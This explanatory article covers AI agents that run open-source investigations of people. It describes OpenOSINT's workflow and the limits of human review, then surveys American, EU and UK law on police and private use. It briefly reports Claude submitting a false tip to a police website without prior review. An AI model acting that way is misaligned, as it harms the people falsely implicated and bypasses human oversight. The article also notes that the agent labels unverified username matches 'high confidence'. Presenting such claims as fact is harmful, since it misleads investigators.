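# Autonomous AI agents that investigate people and organizations

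## What an AI agent does when it investigates someone

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model, usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Someone gives the agent a goal and a set of tools, and the model chooses each step, such as running a search, opening a page or querying a database, based on what it has found so far. An agent that investigates a person or an organization is doing open-source intelligence (OSINT), which means gathering information from public sources, such as websites, social media and official registers, and drawing conclusions from it. Police analysts, journalists and private investigators have long done this work by hand.

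Gathering information from public sources is older than the internet. *The AI Spy*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of BBC staff who listened to foreign radio broadcasts during the Second World War to follow enemy activity. The web has since made far more material public than people can read. AI models were first used to help with single tasks, such as translating a page or summarizing a report. An agent also decides where to look next.

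### One run, step by step

OpenOSINT is a convenient example because its workings are public. Tommaso Bertocchi put the free program on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2026. After about four weeks it had 476 stars (user bookmarks), according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

A run starts when the operator, who sets the task and receives the findings, types a short request in plain English naming the subject, the person or organization to investigate. Bertocchi's *I built an AI agent that runs autonomous OSINT investigations* shows a session in which the operator types one line and provides only an email address. The model first requests a set of ready-made web queries, then a lookup of online services where the address has an account, which finds Spotify, WordPress, Gravatar and Office365. A check of known data breaches finds the address in two, at LinkedIn and Adobe.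 The model then searches more than 300 platforms for a username taken from the earlier results and finds accounts on GitHub, Reddit, Hacker News and Twitter. Finally, it writes a report with the summary "Single target — high confidence," and the program saves it.

To look something up, the model issues a structured request and stops. Ordinary code runs the lookup against the live service, adds the output to the session record and sends that record back to the model, which either requests another lookup or writes the report. The version of this loop that Bertocchi published has no rule for how many sources are enough, so the run ends when the model stops requesting lookups.

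Bertocchi argues that this design rules out invented results, because the model always receives a tool's real output before it continues. He writes in *I built an AI agent that does OSINT investigations from your terminal* that an earlier version, which had to extract the model's requests from its free text, was more fragile. The argument is sound for each tool's raw output, but not for the report, which the model composes, or for the inferences that connect its findings. A username search shows that accounts with a certain name exist on four sites. No lookup in the demonstration tests whether one person holds all four, so "high confidence" is simply the model's wording. In a second sample run, the report contains an "Ambiguity Check" that declares a single target after just two lookups, one for accounts and one for breaches.

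A fixed search script runs the same lookups in the same order for every address. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues write in *A Framework for Embedding Generative and Agentic AI in Open Source Intelligence* that most earlier uses of AI in OSINT relied on fixed pipelines or single-task scripts, which cannot decide what information to seek or change course as evidence comes in. OpenOSINT includes an AI agent but also lets an operator run any single lookup directly, without AI. A script is less flexible than an agent but easier to supervise, because anyone can read in advance what it will search. An agent's searches become known only during the run, and a second run may make different ones.

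A plain chatbot answers from what its model learned in training, without contacting any outside system, and it can be out of date or wrong about a private individual. An agent queries live services about the subject, so its findings are more current. (Many chatbots now search the web too, and to that extent they are agents.) By the time anyone reads the agent's findings, outside services have received queries about the subject, and a file about the subject exists on somebody's computer.

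### How much the agent does alone

Two agents built on the same model can leave very different amounts of work to a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a choice that an agent's builders make, separate from how capable the model is and what the agent's tools allow it to do. An agent that runs unattended all day with only a calculator has high autonomy but can do little, while one with many tools that keeps stopping to ask has low autonomy but can do a lot. An agent used for an investigation needs limits on both its autonomy and its tools, because limiting one does not limit the other.

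Feng and colleagues define five levels of agent autonomy by the user's role. At the first level, the user plans and the agent helps on request. At the second, they share the planning and the work. At the third, the agent leads and consults the user for their preferences and expertise. At the fourth, it contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action. At the fifth, the user can only watch a log and press an emergency off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that organizations build for themselves, uses the same scale and applies stricter governance to the higher levels.

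These levels describe a person's role while the agent is running. Investigations also differ in who, if anyone, reviews the finished report before it affects the subject. Three arrangements matter most in practice.

A person may review each lookup before the agent runs it, and can stop a search that has strayed from the subject to a relative, such as a sister. This review is slow and boring, and bored reviewers approve lookups without checking them. Feng and colleagues list this "rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of agents that depend on approval, along with the difficulty of getting an agent to recognize which of its actions are consequential.

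A person may instead review only the report, which is how OpenOSINT works by default. It shows each lookup on the screen as it happens but does not wait for approval. The reviewer can still prevent action on a wrong conclusion, but the intrusion has already happened. Errors are also harder to spot in a finished report. If the agent mistakes a stranger's username for the target's early on, every later search builds on the mistake, and the reviewer sees only a coherent account. The framework by Palmieri and colleagues, which they tried out on a missing-persons scenario, is somewhere in between, as the agent escalates high-priority findings for human review. This gives the reviewer less to read, but the agent does the ranking, so nobody may see a finding that it wrongly ranks low.

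An agent may also act before anyone has seen its work. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) describes how Claude submitted a tip through a form on a police website, and a spam filter stopped it before it reached detectives.

### Who uses such agents, and on whom

The users range from states to people on dating apps. Police forces and intelligence agencies were the traditional users of OSINT, and immigration agencies now use AI agents to trace people. Employers look into applicants, and compliance teams look into companies and their owners to check a firm's customers and partners for links to crime or sanctions. Among journalists, the investigative group Bellingcat made its name with open sources, and BBC Eye, the BBC's investigations team, has its own AI system. Among private individuals, Communications of the ACM mentions dating-app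 users who run a match's photograph through an image search, and the Sedition Hunters, volunteers who helped the FBI identify participants in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

An investigation can start without a name. *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026) reports on OS Investigate, a product of the surveillance-camera company Flock. According to an investigation by the magazine WIRED, police can use it to search for people by how they move, without a license plate, name or crime.

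Organizations are easier to identify than people. A company usually has a unique registration number, and it leaves official filings and technical records such as its web domain registration. A person may share a name with thousands of others, and has various email addresses, phone numbers and usernames, some of them abandoned or reused by strangers. The 16 tools that OpenOSINT advertises fall roughly into these two groups, with email, username and phone lookups for people and domain, certificate and network lookups for organizations.

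Bertocchi treats people and organizations differently in the paid, hosted version of OpenOSINT, which covers only internet addresses and domain names. Its terms exclude searches for personal data about individuals and any use of leaked data. The free version does both, with a notice that it is for authorized use only and that users alone are responsible for obeying the law. People and organizations are hard to separate in any case, because companies have directors, domains have registrants, and one of OpenOSINT's tools can return email addresses that it finds in publicly shared computer code. An inquiry into a firm can therefore become an inquiry into its staff within a step or two, without the operator asking for that.

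### Leads, evidence and the terms for judging them

An agent produces leads, which are findings that justify further inquiry but prove nothing by themselves. Evidence can support a conclusion before someone entitled to decide, such as a court or a disciplinary panel. For example, if an agent reports that the username on a threatening post matches the one a former employee uses on a chess site, the match is a lead. Lawfully obtained records from the platform where the threat was posted would be evidence if they tied the post to the employee's phone. Sarah Cammarata, a corporate intelligence analyst, told Communications of the ACM that anything from a language model needs to be checked two or three times against other sources, because a false answer can look plausible.

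Precision and recall measure how well an agent identifies people. Precision is the share of its identifications that are right, and recall is the share of all possible identifications that it makes correctly. Suppose an agent must find the social media accounts of 100 people, who have one each. It names an account for 80 of them, and 60 of those are correct. Its precision is 60 out of 80, or 75%, and its recall is 60 out of 100, or 60%. An agent that answers only when the match is obvious will have high precision but low recall, so a buyer can't judge an agent well if the vendor quotes only one figure.

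Precision also depends on something outside the agent, the base rate: how common the thing searched for is among the cases searched. Imagine a check of 10,000 job applicants for a fraud conviction, with a tool that catches 99% of those who have one and wrongly flags 1% of those who do not. If 10 applicants have a conviction, the tool flags about 10 people rightly and 100 wrongly, and roughly nine in ten of the people under suspicion are innocent. If 1,000 applicants have one, the same tool flags 990 rightly and 90 wrongly. With recall *r*, a false-alarm rate *f* and a base rate *b*, the relation is:

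precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

How far a match can be trusted therefore depends on how the investigation started. A detective who already has other reasons to suspect one person starts with a much higher base rate than an employer who runs the entire staff through the same agent, so the detective can trust the same match more.

Chain of custody is the record of where an item came from and who or what has handled it, kept to show that nobody altered it. If an agent saves a copy of a post and the author later deletes the original, the record should give the web address, the time of capture, everyone who has held the file since, and a hash, which is a short string computed from the file that changes if the file changes. Admissibility is whether a court will consider an item. A judge might keep a genuine post from a jury because nobody can show where it came from, and a jury may disbelieve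 an item that was admitted. American courts have faced the question of admissibility with Cybercheck, an automated OSINT product whose reports prosecutors offered in murder trials.

### How much of the research concerns agents

Very little of the published research is about agents in this sense. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, July 2026), a survey of 74 studies, classed four as agentic. Fourteen of the 74 concern unrelated fields such as surgery and quantum computing. Agentic studies make up about one in nine of the 37 that the survey treats as its core. Experts picked the studies by hand, so another team might count a little differently, but it would have to find many more agentic studies to change the conclusion that such research is rare.

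The largest group of studies applies a general-purpose model to a single task. In one, Shafee and colleagues had seven chatbots sort tweets by whether they concerned cybersecurity. GPT-4 scored 0.94 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. At picking out specific names and technical identifiers from the text, all seven did about 25% worse than specialized models. Tests like this don't require the model to choose a source or decide what to look up next, so a good score is weak evidence of how it would conduct an investigation.

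The four agentic papers report little testing. The survey's lead author wrote one of them, which does not disclose its test tasks. Shen and colleagues at Tsinghua University built the most elaborate system, which keeps its memory between sessions and can access the dark web, and published no performance figures for it. Mukhopadhyay and Luther argue for checkpoints where a person must confirm the agent's decisions, but did not measure whether those people catch errors. The fourth paper proposes a way to score OSINT agents that no later study in the collection has used.

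Palmieri and colleagues found no agentic study that tested human oversight, and no study, agentic or not, that recorded its sources well enough for a court. Only one OSINT system had a measured rate of invented or unsupported statements, which was 4% on a carefully curated private document collection. Most of the dated studies appeared between 2023 and 2025 and used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their scores understate what an agent can do at the end of 2026. Even with stronger models, oversight and record-keeping still need to be tested.

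The survey recommends that, for now, models collect and sort material while human analysts remain responsible for verification, reporting and decisions. This is sensible, but it depends on analysts being able to spot false material. In a study by Ranade and colleagues, ten professional threat hunters judged machine-written fake reports to be genuine about as often as real ones. The sample was small, and the fakes came from GPT-2, a 2019 model far weaker than those in use today.

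## Deciding whether police or a government may start

Before starting an agent, a police force or government agency must determine whom it may investigate, in which sources and on what grounds. Most of the relevant statutes and court rulings predate such agents. In the United States, what police and agencies may do depends mainly on where the information comes from. In Europe and Britain, the police must also show why they need the information, even when it is publicly available.

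In Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*, the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson warns of "agentic policing," in which police put all their data into a model, ask it for the likeliest suspect and then work backwards to see if the answer is accurate. This reverses the usual order, in which officers must have some facts before they may search. AI companies and some police agencies reply that officers review whatever the software produces, but that review happens only after the search. Stateline found no consistent national framework for police AI in the United States, and CNA (2026) found that California, Texas, Colorado and Utah had each taken a different approach. Much of the decision about whether police may start therefore depends on the Constitution.

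### What American police may read without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. If what the police do counts as a search, they usually need a warrant, which a judge grants only on probable cause. If it does not, the amendment sets no conditions, so an officer may act on a hunch.

Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), courts have asked whether the police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. The Supreme Court excluded from Fourth Amendment protection anything a person knowingly exposes to the public. This includes open profiles, public posts and company filings, so the Fourth Amendment does not stop a detective from using an agent to search them without any suspicion. In cases about bank records (1976) and dialed telephone numbers (1979), the Court also excluded much of what people give to businesses, a rule lawyers call the third-party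 doctrine.

Federal regulations cover many of the federally funded criminal intelligence databases that police agencies share. An agency may keep information about a person in these databases only if it reasonably suspects that person of a crime, and it may not record political or religious views that have no direct link to the crime. An agent's search can therefore be lawful even if storing its report in such a database would be illegal.

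### Phone location: Carpenter and Chatrie

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) was the first large exception to the third-party doctrine. Investigators of a series of store robberies had obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had used. They had a court order, but it required less than probable cause. The Court held, five to four, that obtaining the records was a search. People carry phones everywhere, and the records let police reconstruct anyone's past movements, including those of people nobody suspected at the time. The Court also said that people keep some protection when they go out in public, as Root (2026) recalls in *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case*.

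On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended that rule in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in 2019, police knew little about him except that he had seemed to be talking on a phone. They obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to provide data on every phone within 150 meters of the credit union around the time of the robbery. Google first gave them an hour of anonymized data. Officers narrowed the list and received two hours of movements for the remaining phones, then narrowed it again and received three names. One was Okello Chatrie, who pleaded guilty and appealed.

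Six justices agreed that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search. Google's records located a phone to within about 20 meters roughly every two minutes. The government argued that two hours was too short to matter, but the Court answered that the amendment's protection does not depend on how much information the police obtain. The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn the feature on. The Court was not persuaded, partly because Google had repeatedly prompted users to turn it on and often warned that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise.

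The Court left the court of appeals to decide whether the warrant itself was valid. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have ruled the search unconstitutional because no judge supervised the narrowing of the list. The same objection would apply if an agent narrowed the list. Chatrie will probably gain nothing, since courts generally admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a defective warrant. Google has moved location histories onto users' own phones, but many other apps still collect them, including Starbucks, according to NC Criminal Law.

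Scholars disagree about how far the decision reaches. Law professor Orin Kerr calls it surprising and expansive in *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* describes it as a mostly modest extension of *Carpenter*. Both descriptions are fair, because the holding covers only phone location, but the reasoning could weaken the third-party doctrine for other digital records. An officer who wants to give an agent phone-location records from any company should now expect to need a warrant.

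### Whether many small looks add up to a search

An agent can open hundreds of public pages about one woman in an hour, and together they may show where she lives, whom she is seeing and when her house is empty. Under the mosaic theory, many observations that are each lawful can add up to a search. A federal appeals court in Washington adopted this theory in *United States v. Maynard* (2010), after police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks. The judges reasoned that anyone might see the car on one trip, but no stranger would see every trip for a month, and the pattern reveals more than the trips do separately. For example, a visit to a gynecologist reveals little unless a visit to a baby-supply store follows it.

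The Supreme Court decided the same case, as *United States v. Jones* (2012), on the narrower ground that police had physically attached the tracker to the car. But five justices, in separate opinions, accepted that long-term tracking could intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Justice Alito observed that the expense of surveillance used to protect people, since following someone for weeks took a large team. AI agents can likewise do the reading in an investigation without a large team. In 2021 another federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to Baltimore's surveillance planes, which photographed most of the city by day, even though anyone overhead could have seen the same streets.

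One objection to the theory, which Kerr developed in a 2012 article, is that nobody can say when collecting information becomes a search. Before the run starts, an officer needs to know whether an agent's reading would become a search at the fortieth page or the four-hundredth, and whether pages that another agency read last year count. The officer also needs to know whether, if the police go too far, a court must exclude everything they found or only the excess. The theory does not answer these questions. Another objection, that a person who has no privacy in any single trip has none in a hundred trips, is weaker because people learn things from combinations that the separate items do not contain.

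Chatrie makes the mosaic argument harder to apply to public posts. The majority denied that Fourth Amendment protection begins only once an intrusion "goes too far," but the mosaic argument needs such a point. The majority also relied on the fact that phone users do not really share their location in the ordinary sense, whereas people who post publicly do share their posts. On the other hand, it was troubled that police could pick what they wanted from an all-encompassing database, and some agents can do much the same. Neither Carpenter nor Chatrie makes reading public posts a search, however many are read. A police force still takes a legal risk if it lets an agent assemble a picture of someone's whole life from such posts, and the risk is greater if the result is a record of the person's movements.

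### Bought data and hired investigators

An agency can also buy records instead of demanding them. Data brokers sell location histories gathered from phone apps, and government lawyers have argued that buying what any company could buy is not a search. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that two immigration and border agencies and the Secret Service had used such data without following their own privacy rules. According to Tom's Hardware's *US judge sides with Anthropic*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, pointed out that the government can buy information on the average American. An AI agent makes such purchases far more useful because it can match millions of records to names and posts.

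Chatrie does not settle whether police may buy phone-location data without a warrant. Justice Kagan's introduction describes an intrusion that occurs when police "demand the information," and a purchase is not a demand. But the Court's reasons concern what the records reveal about their owner, and they reveal the same things when police buy them. A 2025 Montana statute stops the state's own agencies from buying data to avoid the warrant requirement. Elsewhere, the cautious course is to get a warrant for bought phone-location data until a court rules on it.

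Police and governments cannot avoid the Fourth Amendment by hiring a contractor either. The amendment restricts anyone who acts as an instrument of the government, but not private people who search on their own initiative and pass on what they find. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), an automated filter at AOL had flagged one image attached to an email. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children then opened the email and its other attachments. A federal appeals court held that the center, although formally a private nonprofit, had carried out a government search. A vendor that runs an agent at a police force's request is more clearly an instrument of the government, so the force should assume that the vendor may do only what the force's own officers may do.

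### The European Union

In the EU, police need a legal basis even to collect public information. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which each member state has written into national law, lets police use personal data only where a law provides for it and their task makes it necessary. A hunch may not be enough for a German or French detective to compile someone's posts, though it would be enough for an American detective to read them.

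Article 10 sets the higher standard of strict necessity for sensitive data such as political opinions, religion, health, sexual orientation and biometric data that identifies a person. Police may use sensitive data that people have plainly made public themselves, but only if they strictly need it. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the parallel rule in general data protection law, that a partner's name counts as sensitive data if it reveals someone's sexual orientation. Agents make strict necessity difficult to meet because they will often infer such information from a subject's photographs and contacts, whether or not the case requires it.

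Article 11 covers decisions made afterwards. It forbids those based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorizes them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. An agent's report is not a decision to arrest. However, the Court of Justice held in 2023, again under general data protection law, that a credit score is an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. A court could treat a list of suspects the same way if officers nearly always act on it, and a signature on the report would then do little to show that a person made the decision.

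The AI Act adds bans that have applied since February 2, 2025. Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. They may use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The act also bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or security camera footage. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes listed in the act.

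The act treats several other police uses as high-risk, including profiling people during an investigation and assessing how reliable evidence is. Systems on the high-risk list can be exempt from its duties if they perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. Most agents that compile information about a named suspect will therefore be high-risk. Their vendors must manage risks, keep technical records and design for human oversight. Police must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use and assign competent people to oversee the agents.

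These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The new date is December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026. The Omnibus also softened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, which now requires only measures that support their learning. Until December 2027, the directive and the bans are the main EU limits on a police agent. Neither the directive nor the act covers work done purely for national security.

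### The United Kingdom

British law comes closest to setting a threshold for open profiles. Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, surveillance is "directed" if it is covert, part of a specific investigation and likely to obtain private information about someone. Directed surveillance needs an authorization, which in the police normally comes from a superintendent, who must believe that it is necessary and proportionate. (Scotland has a similar act of its own.)

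The Home Office's code of practice applies this to the internet. An officer is unlikely to need authorization to search a name once to see whether the person has an online presence, but probably needs it to keep returning to a profile or to systematically collect and record what is there. Authorization is more likely to be needed if the work builds up a picture of someone's lifestyle, combines several sources or takes in friends and family. It may be needed even when posts are public, because people who post openly do not expect the state to use their posts for covert monitoring.

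Repeated viewing, which officers sometimes use as a simplified test, is a poor guide to whether an agent's search needs authorization. The OpenOSINT run described earlier combined sources and recorded the results after one request, and police who did the same could reach the threshold on the first run. The code partly covers this by warning that searches by a third party or with a search tool may also need authorization. A force should decide whether it needs authorization before the agent starts, because there may be no second visit to prompt the question.

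### Personas that talk to suspects

Some agents also write to people. Massive Blue, a New York company, sells police a product called Overwatch, whose AI personas talk to suspects on social media and by text message. 404 Media's *This 'College Protester' Isn't Real. It's an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* (2025) describes company documents that list targets including suspected traffickers, "college protesters" and "radicalized" activists. According to Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*, Overwatch scans open channels for potential suspects, then adopts a persona. Liberty Nation's *Overwatch AI personas go undercover for cops online* reports a $360,000 contract with Pinal County, Arizona, for up to 50 personas, paid from a grant meant to prevent human trafficking. 404 Media knew of no arrests from the product as of summer 2024. In August 2026, a company was still marketing such personas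 to police departments across the country, according to KUAR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues*.

American law on undercover work is permissive. The Supreme Court held in 1966 that the Fourth Amendment does not protect someone who confides in an informant, so a persona generally needs no warrant to start a conversation. Two limits apply later. Police may not entrap people, and in *Jacobson v. United States* (1992) the Court overturned a man's conviction because the government had spent 26 months writing to him before he broke the law and could not prove he was disposed to break it before the letters began. A program can put the same pressure on hundreds of people at almost no cost. Once prosecutors have charged someone, the police may not draw out statements about that charge without a lawyer present, so a persona that keeps chatting after an indictment could make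 the transcript unusable.

Protest is lawful, so an officer who sends an AI persona into a protest group without suspecting a crime has no investigation to justify it. Members who suspect that one of them is a police program may stop speaking or leave.

Police in Livonia, Michigan, used AI in a more limited way. According to Bot Mutiny's *Livonia Police Used AI-Generated Teen Photo, Clearview AI and Flock in Sting* (2026), an officer posed as a 15-year-old boy on a dating app with an AI-generated photograph. The officer conducted the conversation, and can tell a court who first proposed a meeting and why they sent each reply. If the persona were automated, a court would need a complete log to establish who proposed the meeting, and might have no way to learn why each reply was sent.

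In Britain, someone who forms or maintains a relationship to obtain information covertly is a "covert human intelligence source." The police must authorize each source separately from any surveillance, and must make one officer responsible for the source day to day and another responsible for general oversight. The definition refers to a person, so it does not clearly cover software. The safest reading is that the officer who deploys an AI persona is the source, since otherwise a force could avoid the safeguards by automating the conversation. One officer could hardly give 50 simultaneous relationships the supervision these rules are meant to ensure.

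### Limits that developers set

Even a lawful investigation may breach the terms of the company that built the model. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibits predictive policing and tracking a person's location or communications without consent. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits using only profiling or personal traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. Police who buy an investigation product may never have seen the policy of the underlying model's developer, so they have to ask the vendor about it. Developers can also agree on different terms with particular customers, as Anthropic did for national security work.

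Those terms led to a dispute in 2026 between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) summarizes the court's account of the events. Anthropic's contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for "mass surveillance of Americans." In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered Claude removed within 180 days. Anthropic said in its complaint, quoted in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, that the department had previously agreed to both limits.

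Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on free speech, due process and administrative law grounds, though she wrote that the department was "undisputedly free" to choose its AI vendor, as MeriTalk reported. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other statute. That designation also affects contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). CCIA, a technology industry association, objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

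Both cases concerned how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms, and neither decided when mass surveillance is lawful. A developer's limit on how its model is used is a useful addition to legal limits, but a poor substitute for them. It can prevent an agency from using one model for an investigation, but an agency that dislikes the limit can choose another developer, and the people under investigation are not parties to the contract.

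### What the authorizing officer should write down

The officer who approves an investigation should be able to answer these questions in writing before the agent starts:

1. What crime or other lawful task is this for, and which facts connected the subject to it before any agent ran? "Intelligence gathering" is not an answer.
2. Which sources may the agent open, and which of them require a warrant or other authorization? The answer should cover phone location, bought data and license-plate records that another agency collected for a different purpose.
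3. What could the agent reveal about the subject's politics, religion, health or sex life, and why does the case need it?
4. Whose information will it collect besides the subject's, and what will happen to that information?
5. Why would a narrower search, or an officer with a browser, not be enough?
6. When will the agent stop, and who can extend the run?
7. May it contact anyone? If so, which named officer is responsible for every message?
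8. Do the vendor's contract and the developer's policy allow this use?
9. Who will check the result, and against what, before anyone acts on it? Angela Lipps spent five months in jail after a mistaken facial recognition match, although, as Vagle, in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, recounts, she could prove that she had been in another state.

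## Deciding whether a company or private person may start

A bank, an employer or a former partner needs no warrant to use an agent to investigate someone. They usually defend the investigation by saying that everything the agent read was public. In the United States, this is often enough to justify the search itself. Congress has passed no general privacy statute for private companies, and California's privacy law, the best known of the state laws, largely exempts information that people have made public themselves. The defense is much weaker once the agent's report helps decide whether someone gets a job, a loan or an insurance policy. In the European Union, the defense fails even for the search itself, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including a public Instagram post.

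### What the GDPR requires before a search

An operator needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6 of the GDPR before collecting personal data. Consent is unsuitable if the subject is not supposed to know about the investigation. Legal obligation mainly applies to banks and other firms that must vet their customers. Most private investigations rely on legitimate interests. To use this basis, the operator must have a genuine and lawful interest, the search must be necessary for it, and the subject's interests and rights must not outweigh it.

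An insurer that doubts a claimant's back injury has a legitimate interest in his public skiing photographs from the following month. It would struggle to justify reading ten years of his posts, or his daughter's. People's reasonable expectations also count. Necessity is the hardest to show for an agent, because the operator has to justify searches that the agent has not yet chosen. The operator can address this by restricting the agent's sources and dates in advance.

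Legitimate interests alone do not justify using sensitive data, such as data about health or union membership. Article 9 permits its use only on listed grounds. One of these, which also applies to the police, is that the person has plainly made the data public. A photograph in which a friend has tagged the person does not meet that condition. Article 10 is even stricter about data on criminal convictions, which a private operator may handle only where a law authorizes it.

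A German employer broke the rule on health data when it hired detectives to watch an employee who had called in sick. They noted how he moved, which the courts treated as health data. He won €1,500, and Germany's highest labor court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht, dismissed both sides' appeals in *8 AZR 225/23* (2024). An agent that reads an employee's public running log collects the same kind of information.

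Operators of agents are especially likely to overlook Article 14. It requires anyone who obtains personal data from a source other than the person concerned to tell that person who holds the data, why, what kinds of data they hold and where it came from. The notice is due within a month, or sooner if the operator contacts the person or passes the data on before then. The operator may withhold it if it would seriously impair the purpose of the investigation, for example by prompting a suspected embezzler to destroy records, or if giving it would take disproportionate effort. The duty also covers relatives and colleagues whose details end up in the file.

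Private companies face much the same limit on fully automated decisions as police do. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, they may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law permits it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human reconsider it. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of a fully automated decision. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, loosened this rule in 2025 for decisions that do not use sensitive data.

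### Private curiosity and journalism

The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity, so a woman who has an agent check a man's name before a first date is probably exempt. She loses the exemption if she posts the results to a public group, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2003 that publishing people's details to an unlimited audience online is not a household activity. The court has also applied the exemption narrowly offline, refusing it in 2014 to a man whose home security camera filmed the street.

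National law gives journalists broader protection, because Article 85 leaves each country to reconcile data protection with free expression. People who are not professional journalists can also qualify for the exemption. In 2019 the court accepted that a man who filmed police officers in a Latvian station and put the video on YouTube might have been doing journalism, provided that his aim was to inform the public. A company that compiles a file on a critic and shows it only to its lawyers does not have that aim, even if it calls the file "research".

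### Clearview AI

Regulators have tested these rules most thoroughly on Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches. Its crawlers copy faces and additional information from the public internet, according to the summary of the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). A customer uploads a photograph and gets other pictures of the same person, with links to where they appeared.

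Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The regulators found that Clearview had no lawful basis for its database and that using public pictures did not give it one. The fines, which total roughly €96 million, are hard to collect because Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that European law applies to it. Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, calls the case a test of Europe's tools for enforcing the GDPR and says the test is going badly.

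Britain's regulator fined Clearview AI £7.5 million in May 2022 for scraping images of UK residents, as ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) recounts. Clearview challenged the fine, and a tribunal overturned it in 2023 because the company's customers were by then foreign police and security agencies. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling. It held that a private company cannot claim its customers' exemption, and that collecting and sorting data automatically for possible later use can count as monitoring people's behavior. The law covers foreign companies that monitor people in Britain, so the second holding matters to any American vendor whose agent profiles people in London.

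Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for October 19–21, 2026. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that Clearview argues it does not monitor behavior and that an order to delete data could end its business. Privacy International, a campaign group that joined the case, replied that serving foreign police does not exempt Clearview, according to Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*. Even if Clearview loses, the appeal would not settle the fine. RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) explains that the Upper Tribunal decided only jurisdiction and sent the rest of the case back to the lower tribunal.

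Clearview's experience is a poor guide for most companies, because they have European staff, customers or bank accounts that a regulator can reach. Customers are also responsible for their own searches. In 2021, Sweden's data protection regulator fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview.

American plaintiffs sued Clearview AI under an Illinois statute about biometric data. Their settlement gave them a stake in the company instead of cash, but a federal appeals court threw it out in July 2026. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that the judges wanted a representative of the nationwide class to have agreed to benefits that the judges called "meager."

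### When a dossier becomes a consumer report

The main American limit on private dossiers is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, which covers far more than credit. Its sponsor, Senator William Proxmire, was worried about a company that had files on 45 million people. The files recorded people's drinking and adultery, based largely on talks with neighbors.

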